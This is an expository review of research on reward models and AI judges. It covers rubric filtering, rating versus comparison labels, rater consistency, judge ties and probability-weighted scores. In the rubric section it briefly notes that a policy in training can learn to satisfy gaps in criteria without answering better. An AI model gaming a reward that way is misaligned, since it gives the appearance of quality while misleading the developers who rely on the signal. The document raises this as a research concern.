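A criterion can seem to separate responses only because the judge is inconsistent. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, distinguish the two cases by repeating each judgment. Let p be the chance that the judge marks a particular response as meeting a criterion. Across the responses to a prompt,

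variance of the verdicts = variance of p + average of p × (1 − p)

The first term comes from stable differences between responses and the second from noise. Suppose a judge always passes half of the responses on one criterion and always fails the other half. The variance is 0.25, all from stable differences. On another criterion, the judge passes each response at random half the time. The variance is again 0.25, all from noise. A single verdict per response can't distinguish these criteria, because about half the responses pass in both cases.

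Yin and colleagues have the judge mark each of 16 responses five times, then average the verdicts, which divides the noise by five. They keep a criterion if there is at least a 55% probability that the stable differences between responses are as large as the remaining noise. They also keep criteria with very high weights, whatever the noise.

During training on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, more than 40% of the criterion signals were unstable. Dropping unreliable criteria raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score from 46.2% to 49.7%. The comparison policy's reward also averaged five verdicts, so the extra judging does not explain the gain. Dropping the same share of criteria at random lowered the score to 43.1%. In a blind comparison on 100 health questions, experts preferred the new policy's answer 72 times and the old policy's 9 times.

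The filter needs careful tuning. With a threshold of 40%, it removed under 2% of the criteria and the score was 46.7%. With a threshold of 70%, it removed about 26% and the score fell to 44.6%, which is worse than using no filter.

Stable verdicts can also be wrong. Turning off random sampling made the judge more consistent but reduced its agreement with experts by more than 15%. A judge that always rates confident-sounding answers as accurate would pass the filter. Yin and colleagues report that on legal and financial tasks the filter raised agreement between the training signal and experts from 72.2% to 95.9%. Filtering can't account for all of that increase, because it dropped only about 15% of the judgments. The experts also labeled the two versions under different instructions and could drop a criterion only in the filtered one, so their blind preferences are better evidence.

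If a judge answers immediately, the probability it assigns to "Yes" estimates p, so one call can replace many repetitions. A judge that reasons first may reach a different conclusion each time, so measuring that variation takes repeated calls. Even strong models give varying grades. When GPT-6 Astra graded the same 100 outputs four times, the total score changed for 24 of them.

### Criteria written before the outputs

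Many of these systems have a model write the rubric from the prompt alone. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Rubrics* that such a rubric can miss the differences between the actual outputs. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B picked the best response 57.0% of the time, but only 50.6% when it first wrote a rubric. In a sample of the failures, another model attributed 34.2% to missing criteria and 24.1% to misaligned or rigid ones.

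In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a user asked how birding differs from bird watching, and a competing system produced criteria about concise wording, clear organization and a neutral tone. An inaccurate response received the higher score, even though the judge had noted the inaccuracy. Gaps like this in the criteria are more dangerous in training, where a policy can learn to satisfy them without answering better.

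Some of the loss in accuracy came from having a weak model write the rubrics. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote them for Qwen3-8B, also from the prompt alone, accuracy returned to 57.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 68.7% with its own rubrics and 68.3% without them. Good rubrics therefore made little difference to accuracy on this benchmark.

The format of the test also matters, because the judges read all the candidates together and could notice the decisive difference without a rubric. A judge that grades one response alone has a greater need for a fixed standard, and shared criteria improved accuracy in the CE-RM experiments. Yue and colleagues also exempt rubrics that people wrote as part of a benchmark, such as HealthBench's.

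Another possible solution is to train the rubric writer. RUBRIC-ARROW rewards a rubric only when it leads to the right order of responses, so the writer should learn what usually separates responses to similar prompts. But training doesn't guarantee useful rubrics. Yue and colleagues tested Rubric-ARM, which also trains both a writer and a judge, and the judge scored 60.8% with the writer's rubrics and 62.0% without them.

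A developer could also write criteria after looking at some outputs. Yazdani and colleagues mention earlier work that builds checklists from the ways candidate responses fail. Each response still gets an absolute score if the developer keeps the same checklist, but if the checklist changes with each group of responses, the score depends on the competing responses, as in listwise judging.

Yue and colleagues prefer a reusable set of instructions for a whole domain, which they call a skill. A skill can include criteria, steps and conditions, such as when accuracy should take priority over following instructions. A strong model drafts several versions from 100 solved cases, and the version that works best on those cases becomes the skill. Skills raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 70.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's to 86.8%. The solved cases came from the same benchmark as the test questions, so some of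 the gain may come from learning the benchmark's conventions. The skills help a judge choose among responses, but the experiments didn't test whether they improve the grade of a single response.

### Scoring sentence by sentence

Developers can also divide the output instead of the standard, which requires no rubric. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, score a response at the end of every sentence and treat each change as that sentence's score:

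sentence score = score of the text up to its end − score of the text before it

Suppose the running score starts at 0 and is 1.0, 0.4 and 1.9 after the first, second and third sentences. The sentence scores are then 1.0, −0.6 and 1.5, so the second sentence made the response worse.

The model needs no sentence labels, because it takes a weighted sum of the sentence scores and learns from preferences between whole responses, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The weights must differ, because with equal weights the changes add up to the final score minus the starting one (1.0 − 0.6 + 1.5 = 1.9), and the result would be an ordinary reward model. Qiu and colleagues have the model learn the weights, aiming to give more weight to sentences where the text so far is close in meaning to the full response. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the total in the example would be 0.77.

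The sentence-level model beat an ordinary one by 2.7% on average on RewardBench. It can also give a policy feedback after every sentence instead of only at the end. But RewardBench tests only the total score, not the individual sentence scores, and the preference data only partly determine them. Raising one sentence's weighted score and lowering another's by the same amount changes neither the total nor the loss. If the second sentence cites an invented source, the model could therefore lower the third sentence's score instead. A person can check a verdict that a letter has at most 100 words by counting them, but can't check a sentence score of −0.6, because it doesn't correspond to a specific claim about the text.

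## Can people supply grades worth learning?

Regression reward models learn from human ratings, and a small set of good ratings could also anchor the scale of a judge trained on comparisons. Both uses assume that ratings contain stable information about quality that comparisons leave out. Testing this requires people to rate and compare the same outputs.

### The same answers, rated and compared

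For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected both ratings and preferences for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, which has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Annotators saw a prompt with both responses and rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie. Three to five people labeled most pairs.

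Ratings and comparisons mostly agree. The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. If two responses deserve 2.6 and 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, both round to 3, and only a comparison shows the difference.

Some of that 45.5% probably reflects a tie-breaking rule rather than a difference in quality. The guidelines told annotators to choose the shorter response when two seemed otherwise tied, so annotators who followed the rule would agree even about equally good responses. The guidelines also counted formatting and clarity, which a helpfulness rating may not fully cover.

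Annotators often disagreed about the comparisons. The raw preferences reached only 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar judgments for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart, and another 22% where the three averaged out to no preference. This raised kappa to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings after their outliers were also removed. Part of the increase is automatic because the filter selects judgments that agree with each other, so the two filtered figures don't show that people compare more reliably than they rate.

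### What each kind of label taught a model

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, stronger preferences need a larger lead | 91.5 |
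| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley-Terry with the multiplied loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch were practically equal. They differed by 0.3 points, or about nine of RewardBench's 2,985 tasks, and for each method the researchers reported the saved version that scored highest on RewardBench itself. Models trained on plain choices did somewhat worse than models trained on ratings. Using the strength of preference closed most of that gap, but only with one of the two adjusted losses.

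Combining the labels gave the highest score, 94.1. The last step, from 93.7 to 94.1, used no new labels and only moved the model's weights further in the direction that the second stage of training had moved them. Combining the labels therefore added 0.7 points over ratings alone. Wang and colleagues think the two kinds of label hold complementary information, which fits the 45.5% figure. But the evidence is thin, because training with two of the three Bradley-Terry losses did not improve on the regression model it started from.

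The model's first place on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024 is long out of date. The comparison between formats is less dated, because it depends more on how people label the same responses than on how strong the model is. It shows that a model can learn to order responses about as well from ratings as from comparisons. Unlike the *Poolwise* experiments, RewardBench doesn't test level, so the result can't show whether a model learns anything about level from ratings.

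The trained models' scores also differed in range, which accuracy doesn't measure. The regression model's scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 3 means mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful. The final combined model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering data by a fixed threshold.

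Annotators saw both responses while rating them, so the ratings were not strictly grades of individual outputs. A rater who notices that one response is better may lower the other's rating to reflect the difference.

### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

A more recent experiment separated rating from comparing. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset, PPAINT, from 150 Chinese paintings, 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five specialists in each category first rated each painting on its own, from 1 to 5, on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. While rating, they could consult reference paintings for each level, which is more help than most labelers get. Two days later the same specialists compared paintings in pairs, covering 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category.

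The experts agreed with each other more when they made comparisons than when they gave ratings. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

The experts used the rating scale differently. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Such personal scales are the usual explanation for disagreement, but Kendall's W uses only how each expert orders the paintings, so strictness alone can't lower it. Personal scales can affect W only through ties, which are unavoidable when 50 paintings share five levels and more common when an expert uses mainly the two ends.

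For each quality, an expert rated a painting once but compared it with about 24 others, so errors in the comparisons had more chance to cancel out. To check whether this explained the advantage of comparing, Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. Agreement on single choices, measured by another form of kappa, was 0.373 for real comparisons and 0.306 for those implied by ratings. Averaging therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage.

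Their checks matched the number of judgments and the number of experts, but not the time. The experts spent a total of about 7 hours rating and 108 hours comparing. A ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's, while a ranking from three experts' ratings correlated at 0.910 and took about a fifth of the time. These correlations aren't strictly comparable, because each format has its own panel ranking and three experts make up more of a panel of five than one does. Still, a developer with a fixed budget might get a better ranking from more raters than from more comparisons.

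### Using a few ratings to fix the scale

The comparisons ordered the paintings better than the ratings did but didn't show how good each one was on an absolute scale, so Zhao and colleagues used the ratings to set the scale. For each category and quality, they chose as anchors three to six paintings that had average ratings near 2, 3 or 4 and close agreement among the experts. They then calculated scores from the comparisons while pulling the anchors' scores toward their ratings.

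They did this with two methods, Elo ratings and a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. With anchors, the two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale. Without anchors, the difference was at least 0.282, although both methods still ranked the paintings in much the same order. This is expected given the free constant in the Bradley-Terry model. The results are weaker evidence that the anchored level is correct, because both methods received the same anchors and would also have agreed on a wrong level.

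The researchers applied a similar idea to training in PSDistill, which needs no human labels. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, compared 50 paintings in all possible pairs, and Elo ratings turned the results into scores. The model then placed each further painting by comparing it with ten of those 50. A formula spread the scores between 1 and 5. Finally, the researchers used GRPO to train the same model to score a single painting without comparisons, rewarding it more when its scores ranked paintings in the same order as the calculated scores. Pairs with nearly equal scores counted for less.

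The training raised the model's rank correlation with the experts' combined scores from 0.504 to 0.709. Training on the model's own direct ratings instead raised it to only 0.557, and training on majority votes from its comparisons raised it to 0.628. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, scored 0.746. The training paintings showed only flowers and birds, but the correlation for landscapes also rose, from 0.453 to 0.686.

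These gains support deriving scores from comparisons more than they support collecting grades. PSDistill sets its scale from the highest and lowest Elo ratings in its training set, without using human ratings to define what a 4 looks like. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low overall, but Zhao and colleagues report that the scores were about 40% closer to the experts' scale than those of the next-best method. When they used the experts' plain average ratings as the standard, the rank correlation was 0.621 instead of 0.709.

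### When ratings and comparisons conflict

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reported a much larger conflict between ratings and direct comparisons. Crowdworkers rated a small chatbot's responses on a scale of 1 to 7 and compared 500 pairs of the same responses. The order implied by the ratings differed from the direct comparison in about 60% of pairs.

Most of those differences involved a tie. In 27.5% of pairs, the ratings were equal but the comparison favored one response, and in 17.5%, the ratings differed but the comparison was a tie. In another 14.2%, the ratings and the comparison favored opposite responses. Thirteen workers did the rating and another 13 did the comparing, so the differences don't show that individuals contradicted themselves.

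Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the conflict between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one worker's comparison matched the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to ratings against comparisons gives 63.1%, so the formats conflicted about as much as people did within one format. The formats may still differ somewhat, because the second figure compares two panels, which should agree more closely than a panel and one person.

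The choice of format also affected how trained models scored. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and one on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5, and had each pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared these picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the ratings model raised the win rate from 33.9% to 39.2% and the comparisons model raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the answers separately, the ratings model gained 5.0 points and the comparisons model gained 4.3. Testing only with comparisons may therefore overstate the benefit of training on comparisons.

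### What an overall score leaves out

Ratings can be consistent and still miss something important. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, and another group mark ten kinds of error in them. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

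The low weight may partly come from unreliable error marks. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind, and unreliable marks make the estimated effect of a real error smaller. But crowdworkers also seem to have missed errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues had models write in either a confident or a hesitant tone and checked 300 examples themselves. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors, and they missed more of them in confident texts. The overall scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive a text seemed.

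Marking errors separately only partly helps. When the researchers swapped in a response to a different prompt, raters marked it as less factual, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression apparently spread to the individual marks. Raters in these experiments saw two texts at a time, so the results are more about human attention than about how grading differs from comparing.

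### How steady is one person's judgment?

If people have no settled view of an output, neither grades nor comparisons can recover one. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to their own questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Comparisons between close answers were therefore unstable, although some of the changes were switches to "about the same" rather than reversals.

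Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choice is switched. Fifty annotators picked the better of two responses and then explained why, but on some trials the page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One annotator praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors. This suggests that annotators were weakly attached to their original choices, though they didn't necessarily choose at random. The two responses were no longer side by side, and some annotators may have forgotten the text or not bothered to object.

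Ratings can be just as unsteady. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 683 cases in PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, where the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were, and their ratings of two equivalent wordings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests.

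Other studies found much steadier ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and when they rated the same pair again much later, their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points. They agreed less with each other than with their own earlier ratings, and the correlation between different people's ratings of overall similarity was only 0.467. But similarity may be easier to judge than quality. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses with an average correlation of 0.967 between raters. Correlations this high are easier to reach when responses range from plainly good to plainly bad, and they are weak evidence that raters agree on close cases.

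### Scales, levels or no settled opinion

Ratings could be noisy for three reasons, each with a different remedy. If people use different scales, a developer can subtract each rater's average and divide by the spread of that person's ratings, provided everyone rates enough outputs. If five levels are too few, a longer scale or an extra comparison will recover the lost distinctions. If people have no settled opinion, more levels will mostly record noise, and only clearer criteria or more raters can help.

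| Test | Personal scales | Too few levels | No settled opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person rates an output again days later | Rating stays the same | Rating stays the same | Rating changes |
| Adjust for each rater's average and spread | Raters agree much more | Little change | Little change |
| Use 100 levels instead of five, twice | Few new distinctions | Old ties break the same way each time | Old ties break at random |

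Current evidence points to a mixture of causes. Personal scales clearly appear in PPAINT, but they can't explain why the experts' rankings disagreed. Annotators had consistent preferences between equally rated HelpSteer2 responses, which suggests that five levels are too few for at least some pairs. The retest of chatbot comparisons suggests that opinions about close pairs are often unsettled. If so, a finer scale would help little with those pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of 44 changed scores in PRISM to missing opinions, but they selected cases with large changes and inferred the lack of an opinion from how little there was to judge.

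None of these datasets can distinguish between the explanations. HelpSteer2 has no repeated ratings by the same person, and its annotators saw both responses at once. PPAINT's experts always rated before they compared, and they could rate a painting again after seeing as few as five others. A better test would have the same people rate each output alone and compare it with others, with the two tasks in random order, and repeat both several days later. It would use both a short and a long scale, and include outputs for different prompts to check whether people give a 4 to work of the same quality on each.

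Ghafouri and colleagues propose adding reworded versions of the same item, to catch judgments that depend on phrasing, and several items that test the same quality. Using several items matters because repeating one can't reveal that two people mean different things by a word. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will pass every test of consistency.

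## Do judges miss the differences or fail to express them?

Language models acting as judges often give the same score to outputs of different quality. A judge may be unable to tell the outputs apart, or it may detect a difference that its score doesn't reflect. A judge that can't detect the differences needs more training or a stronger base model. If it detects them but doesn't express them, developers can ask it a different question or read its answer in another way.

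Such ties were common in Landesberg's experiment with Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-5 could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, and it gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reference scores were equal for just 16.1% of pairs. The answers were fairly similar, since three of the four for each prompt came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the fourth from a larger Llama.

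### Agreement that doesn't help with choosing

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Extending Landesberg's example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose a harder prompt has four candidates that are each 0.5 worse, and the judge gives 0.75 to every answer to the easier prompt and 0.25 to every answer to the harder one. Across all eight answers, the judge's scores correlate with true quality at 0.94, because 88% of the variance in quality is between the two prompts. But all answers to the same prompt get the same score, so the scores can't help choose between them.

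Landesberg defines recovery as the share of the possible gain over a random pick that a judge captures. If the judge ties all four candidates for the easier prompt, its pick is random and the recovery is zero. If it ties only the best two and ranks them above the other two, the expected quality of its pick is 0.80 and the recovery is (0.80 − 0.7425) / (0.90 − 0.7425), or about 37%. GPT-5's recovery was 21%, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

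GPT-5 clearly missed some differences. When it gave two answers different scores, it put them in the right order only 67.6% of the time, and ties can't explain those errors. If quality and scores followed bell curves without ties, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, so GPT-5 would have recovered 27%, six points more than it did. Ties probably explain much of that gap, and they may also have lowered the correlation.

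The number of levels doesn't seem to be the main limit. In a simulation by Landesberg that held judge error fixed, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. A judge that spread its scores evenly and independently over 20 levels would tie only 5% of pairs. GPT-5 tied far more pairs because it gave similar answers the same few values. Landesberg also rounded GPT-5's scores to a 20-level scale and saw no change in recovery, which is unsurprising because the scores already had only about 20 values.

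### Why recalibration doesn't bring the differences back

Developers can try to correct a judge's scores afterward by fitting them to reference scores. Landesberg did this for five judges with isotonic regression, which never reverses the order of the scores. The overall correlation with the reference rose by 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

If a judge gives three answers 85, 85 and 80, the recalibration function might turn these into 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. It can't put the third answer first, and it can't tell the first two apart, since their scores are identical. Recalibration can therefore make a judge more accurate about average quality without making it any better at choosing between answers.

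A correction can break ties by using other information, such as the length of each answer. When Landesberg added length, recovery rose by 2.6 points, but the share of untied pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 points because length is an unreliable sign of quality.

### Stronger judges

Landesberg ran the same test with five other judges on about 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Pairs tied | Untied pairs in order | Recovery |
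|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were about equally accurate when they gave the two answers in a pair different scores, but GPT-5.2 did so for far more pairs. The additional pairs were probably among those closer in quality, so GPT-5.2 seems both to notice and to express more differences. The two weakest judges gave ties about as often as Claude but were less accurate on the remaining pairs, so their main problem was telling the answers apart.

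GPT-5.2's results suggest that a plain score from 0 to 100 can work fairly well if the judge is good enough. But Landesberg took the reference scores as given, and if a similar model had produced them, GPT-5.2's agreement with them would be inflated.

### Asking the same judge to compare

One way to check whether a judge can tell apart two answers it scored equally is to show it both and ask which is better. Landesberg did this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in choosing between two answers rose from 21.1% to 61.2%.

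GPT-5 had scored the two answers equally in 3,662 pairs where the reference favored one. When it compared them directly, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. It could therefore recognize differences between many of the answers it had scored equally. Part of the improvement may come from the wording of the comparison prompt, which allowed a tie only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable".

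Landesberg's results for choosing among four answers conflict. In an exploratory test on 3,741 prompts, ranking answers by the comparisons they won raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. But almost none of those prompts had all six possible comparisons. In a stricter test, the judges made all six, and comparing did worse than scoring:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from scores | Recovery from all six comparisons |
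|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. They may do badly partly because a single wrong verdict between the two best answers can change the pick. The samples are small, though, and GPT-5's scores recovered nearly four times as much here as on the main benchmark, so the 40 prompts can't be typical. The large gain on pairs is well supported, but it is unclear when it carries over to larger groups.

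### Differences that appear only side by side

A judge that correctly compares two answers may not have noticed the difference when it graded each one alone. It may have overlooked something that the second answer made apparent.

*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell when an assistant misuses what it knows about a user. In one scenario, a user insists on online courses but later says that hybrid ones are fine. The faulty response still recommends only online programs. It reads well by itself, but its mistake is much easier to see beside a response that accounts for the change.

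The benchmark has 403 such pairs, each with one appropriate response and one containing a deliberate error. When five judges scored the responses separately from 1 to 5, the appropriate response got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs, the two tied in 35.9%, and the faulty response scored higher in about 1%. When the judges saw both responses together, they chose correctly 89.0% of the time. Comparing helps less than the gap between 63.0% and 89.0% suggests, because breaking the ties at random would put about 81% of pairs in the right order.

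The judges also missed errors in a test with no numerical scale. They read one response and decided whether it used the user's information properly, used too little of it or used too much. People recognized 94.4% of the responses that used too little, compared with 63.9% for the best judge in the published comparison. Part of that gap comes from judges detecting a problem but naming the opposite error. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly. Liu and colleagues conclude that judging one response on its own remains difficult, even if the judges do well when given an explicit contrast.

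### Reading the probabilities behind the score

A cleaner test gives the judge the same single response and reads more of its output. Like the continuous scores for rubric criteria, it uses the probabilities that a language model assigns before it writes an answer. Developers usually keep only the likeliest score or sample one, but they can also average over all the possible scores:

mean score = sum of (each possible score × its probability)

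Suppose a judge grades two responses from 1 to 9 and assigns these probabilities:

| Response | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Likeliest score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 8 | 7.8 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0 | 8 | 7.5 |

The judge would write an 8 for both responses, but the means favor A. If the means tend to order tied responses correctly, the judge must have registered differences that don't show in its written scores. The judge's input hasn't changed, so a contrast with the other response can't explain the result.

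Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this with GPT-4o and three smaller judges. Across different models, prompts and benchmarks, the mean was more accurate than the likeliest answer in 92 of 120 cases. These are the results for two of the judges when they scored responses separately on RewardBench, without explaining their scores:

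| Judge | Accuracy with likeliest score | Accuracy with mean score | Pairs tied on likeliest score | Tied pairs that the mean ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Almost all of the gain comes from breaking ties. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so ordering 72% of GPT-4o's ties correctly adds about 3.7 points, close to the measured gain of 4.0. On untied pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

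An accuracy of about 70% on the tied pairs is roughly what we would expect if a judge identified the better response in 40% of them and guessed in the rest. The judge's probabilities therefore reflected some differences that its written scores did not. In many other pairs, the probabilities were little help either.

Offering more levels did not solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's ties on the most likely score rose slightly, from 17% to 20%. Llama's fell from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy stayed about the same. The judges probably favored particular numbers on the longer scale, much as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's experiment.

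The researchers also tried a cautious version of the mean, which lowers a response's score when the distribution has a long tail of low scores. It did slightly better than the ordinary mean on RewardBench, with 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama. This makes sense if a small probability of a very low score sometimes indicates a real fault.

Comparisons lose information in a similar way. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, but only a 45% chance when A comes second. Taking the more likely verdict from each order gives one win to A and one to B, which is a tie, while averaging the probabilities gives A a 67.5% chance. In one setup with Llama, averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

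### Why written reasoning can narrow the distribution

Explaining its reasoning before giving a score may not help a judge grade more finely, because the explanation usually commits the judge to a particular view. If it writes that a response is "clear and mostly accurate, with one minor omission", an 8 may become almost certain. A different explanation might have emphasized the omission and made a 7 just as certain. The probabilities after the first explanation no longer reflect the judge's uncertainty about which view to take.

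Adding an explanation reduced the average standard deviation of the judges' score distributions on RewardBench from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Wang and colleagues used mean scores, judges did better without explanations in 30 of 40 cases. When Llama scored outputs separately, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by 6.6 points with the mean score and by 2.6 points with the most likely score.

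This doesn't show that reasoning is generally bad for judges. The experiments used one prompt design for each format, brief explanations and models that are now old. GPT-4o's most likely scores were slightly more accurate with an explanation (85.1% against 84.0%). For a task such as checking a proof, the benefit of working through the steps may easily outweigh the lost spread.

A developer who wants both can sample several explanations and average their scores, as DeepSeek-GRM does. Landesberg tested repeated scoring without explanations on 500 prompts. With one score per answer, two or more answers tied for the top score on 99% of prompts. Averaging five scores per answer reduced this to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers when they were close gave almost the same accuracy, 51.0%, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

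A majority vote also discards information from repeated comparisons. If a judge compares two responses ten times, six votes for A and four ties should count as a stronger preference than six votes for A and four for B, but a majority vote returns A in both cases. Calibrating to the whole distribution of votes takes into account both A's lead over B and the share of ties. This can distinguish a narrow preference from a clear one, but it can't reveal a fault that the judge overlooks on every run.

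### Do the extra digits make scores more consistent?

If a mean score captures real differences, it should conflict less often with the same judge's direct comparisons. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) tested this on 10,800 pairs of responses. The judge scores each response on a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of five. The method then averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale.

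A conflict occurs when the higher-scored response doesn't win the comparison, or when two responses have equal scores but the comparison favors one. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, finer scores reduced conflicts from 23.32% to 14.89%. Finer scores remove many conflicts by breaking ties, but that doesn't guarantee a lower total, because a broken tie still counts as a conflict if the comparison favors the other response or finds them equal. The decrease is therefore evidence that the finer scores contain some of the information that the judge uses in comparisons, although the two formats still disagree fairly often.

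TrustJudge also includes a theorem that two different distributions can have the same discrete score but different means, as responses A and B do in the example above. The mean loses information too. A judge that puts all its probability on 5 and one that splits it equally between 1 and 9 both have a mean of 5, but only the second suggests that someone should check the response.

Token probabilities are also unreliable as measures of confidence. Landesberg compared three ways of measuring GPT-5's confidence on 490 pairs. In cases where the token probabilities gave answer A an average 98% chance of being better, A was better only 61% of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability worked better. In cases where it stated 88% on average, A was better 76% of the time. So probabilities can help to order responses even when their values are badly wrong.

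### What benchmarks leave out

Most reward-model benchmarks measure only whether a judge puts outputs in the right order, so scoring a pair 9 and 2 earns the same credit as scoring it 7.1 and 7.0. A judge with a badly wrong scale can therefore still do very well on them.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of test in five of its six subject areas. The reward model must score the right answer highest of four. For language models acting as judges, the paper tried both having them pick the best of four answers and having them rate each answer alone, and reported whichever worked better. A judge's place on the leaderboard may therefore not reflect its ability to grade a single answer.

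Counting correct orderings is sensible for best-of-N selection. Across 113 reward models, average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in picking the best of 16 responses. But the benchmark pairs right answers with wrong ones, which makes ties less of a problem. On 300 of its prompts, Landesberg found that 19.4% of pairs were tied and recovery was 86.7%. On pairs from HelpSteer2, 31.7% were tied and recovery was 49.5%.

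Easy examples can hide how poorly a judge grades outputs of similar quality. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each group of four Chatbot Arena responses, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though its scores for the original four answers did not change.

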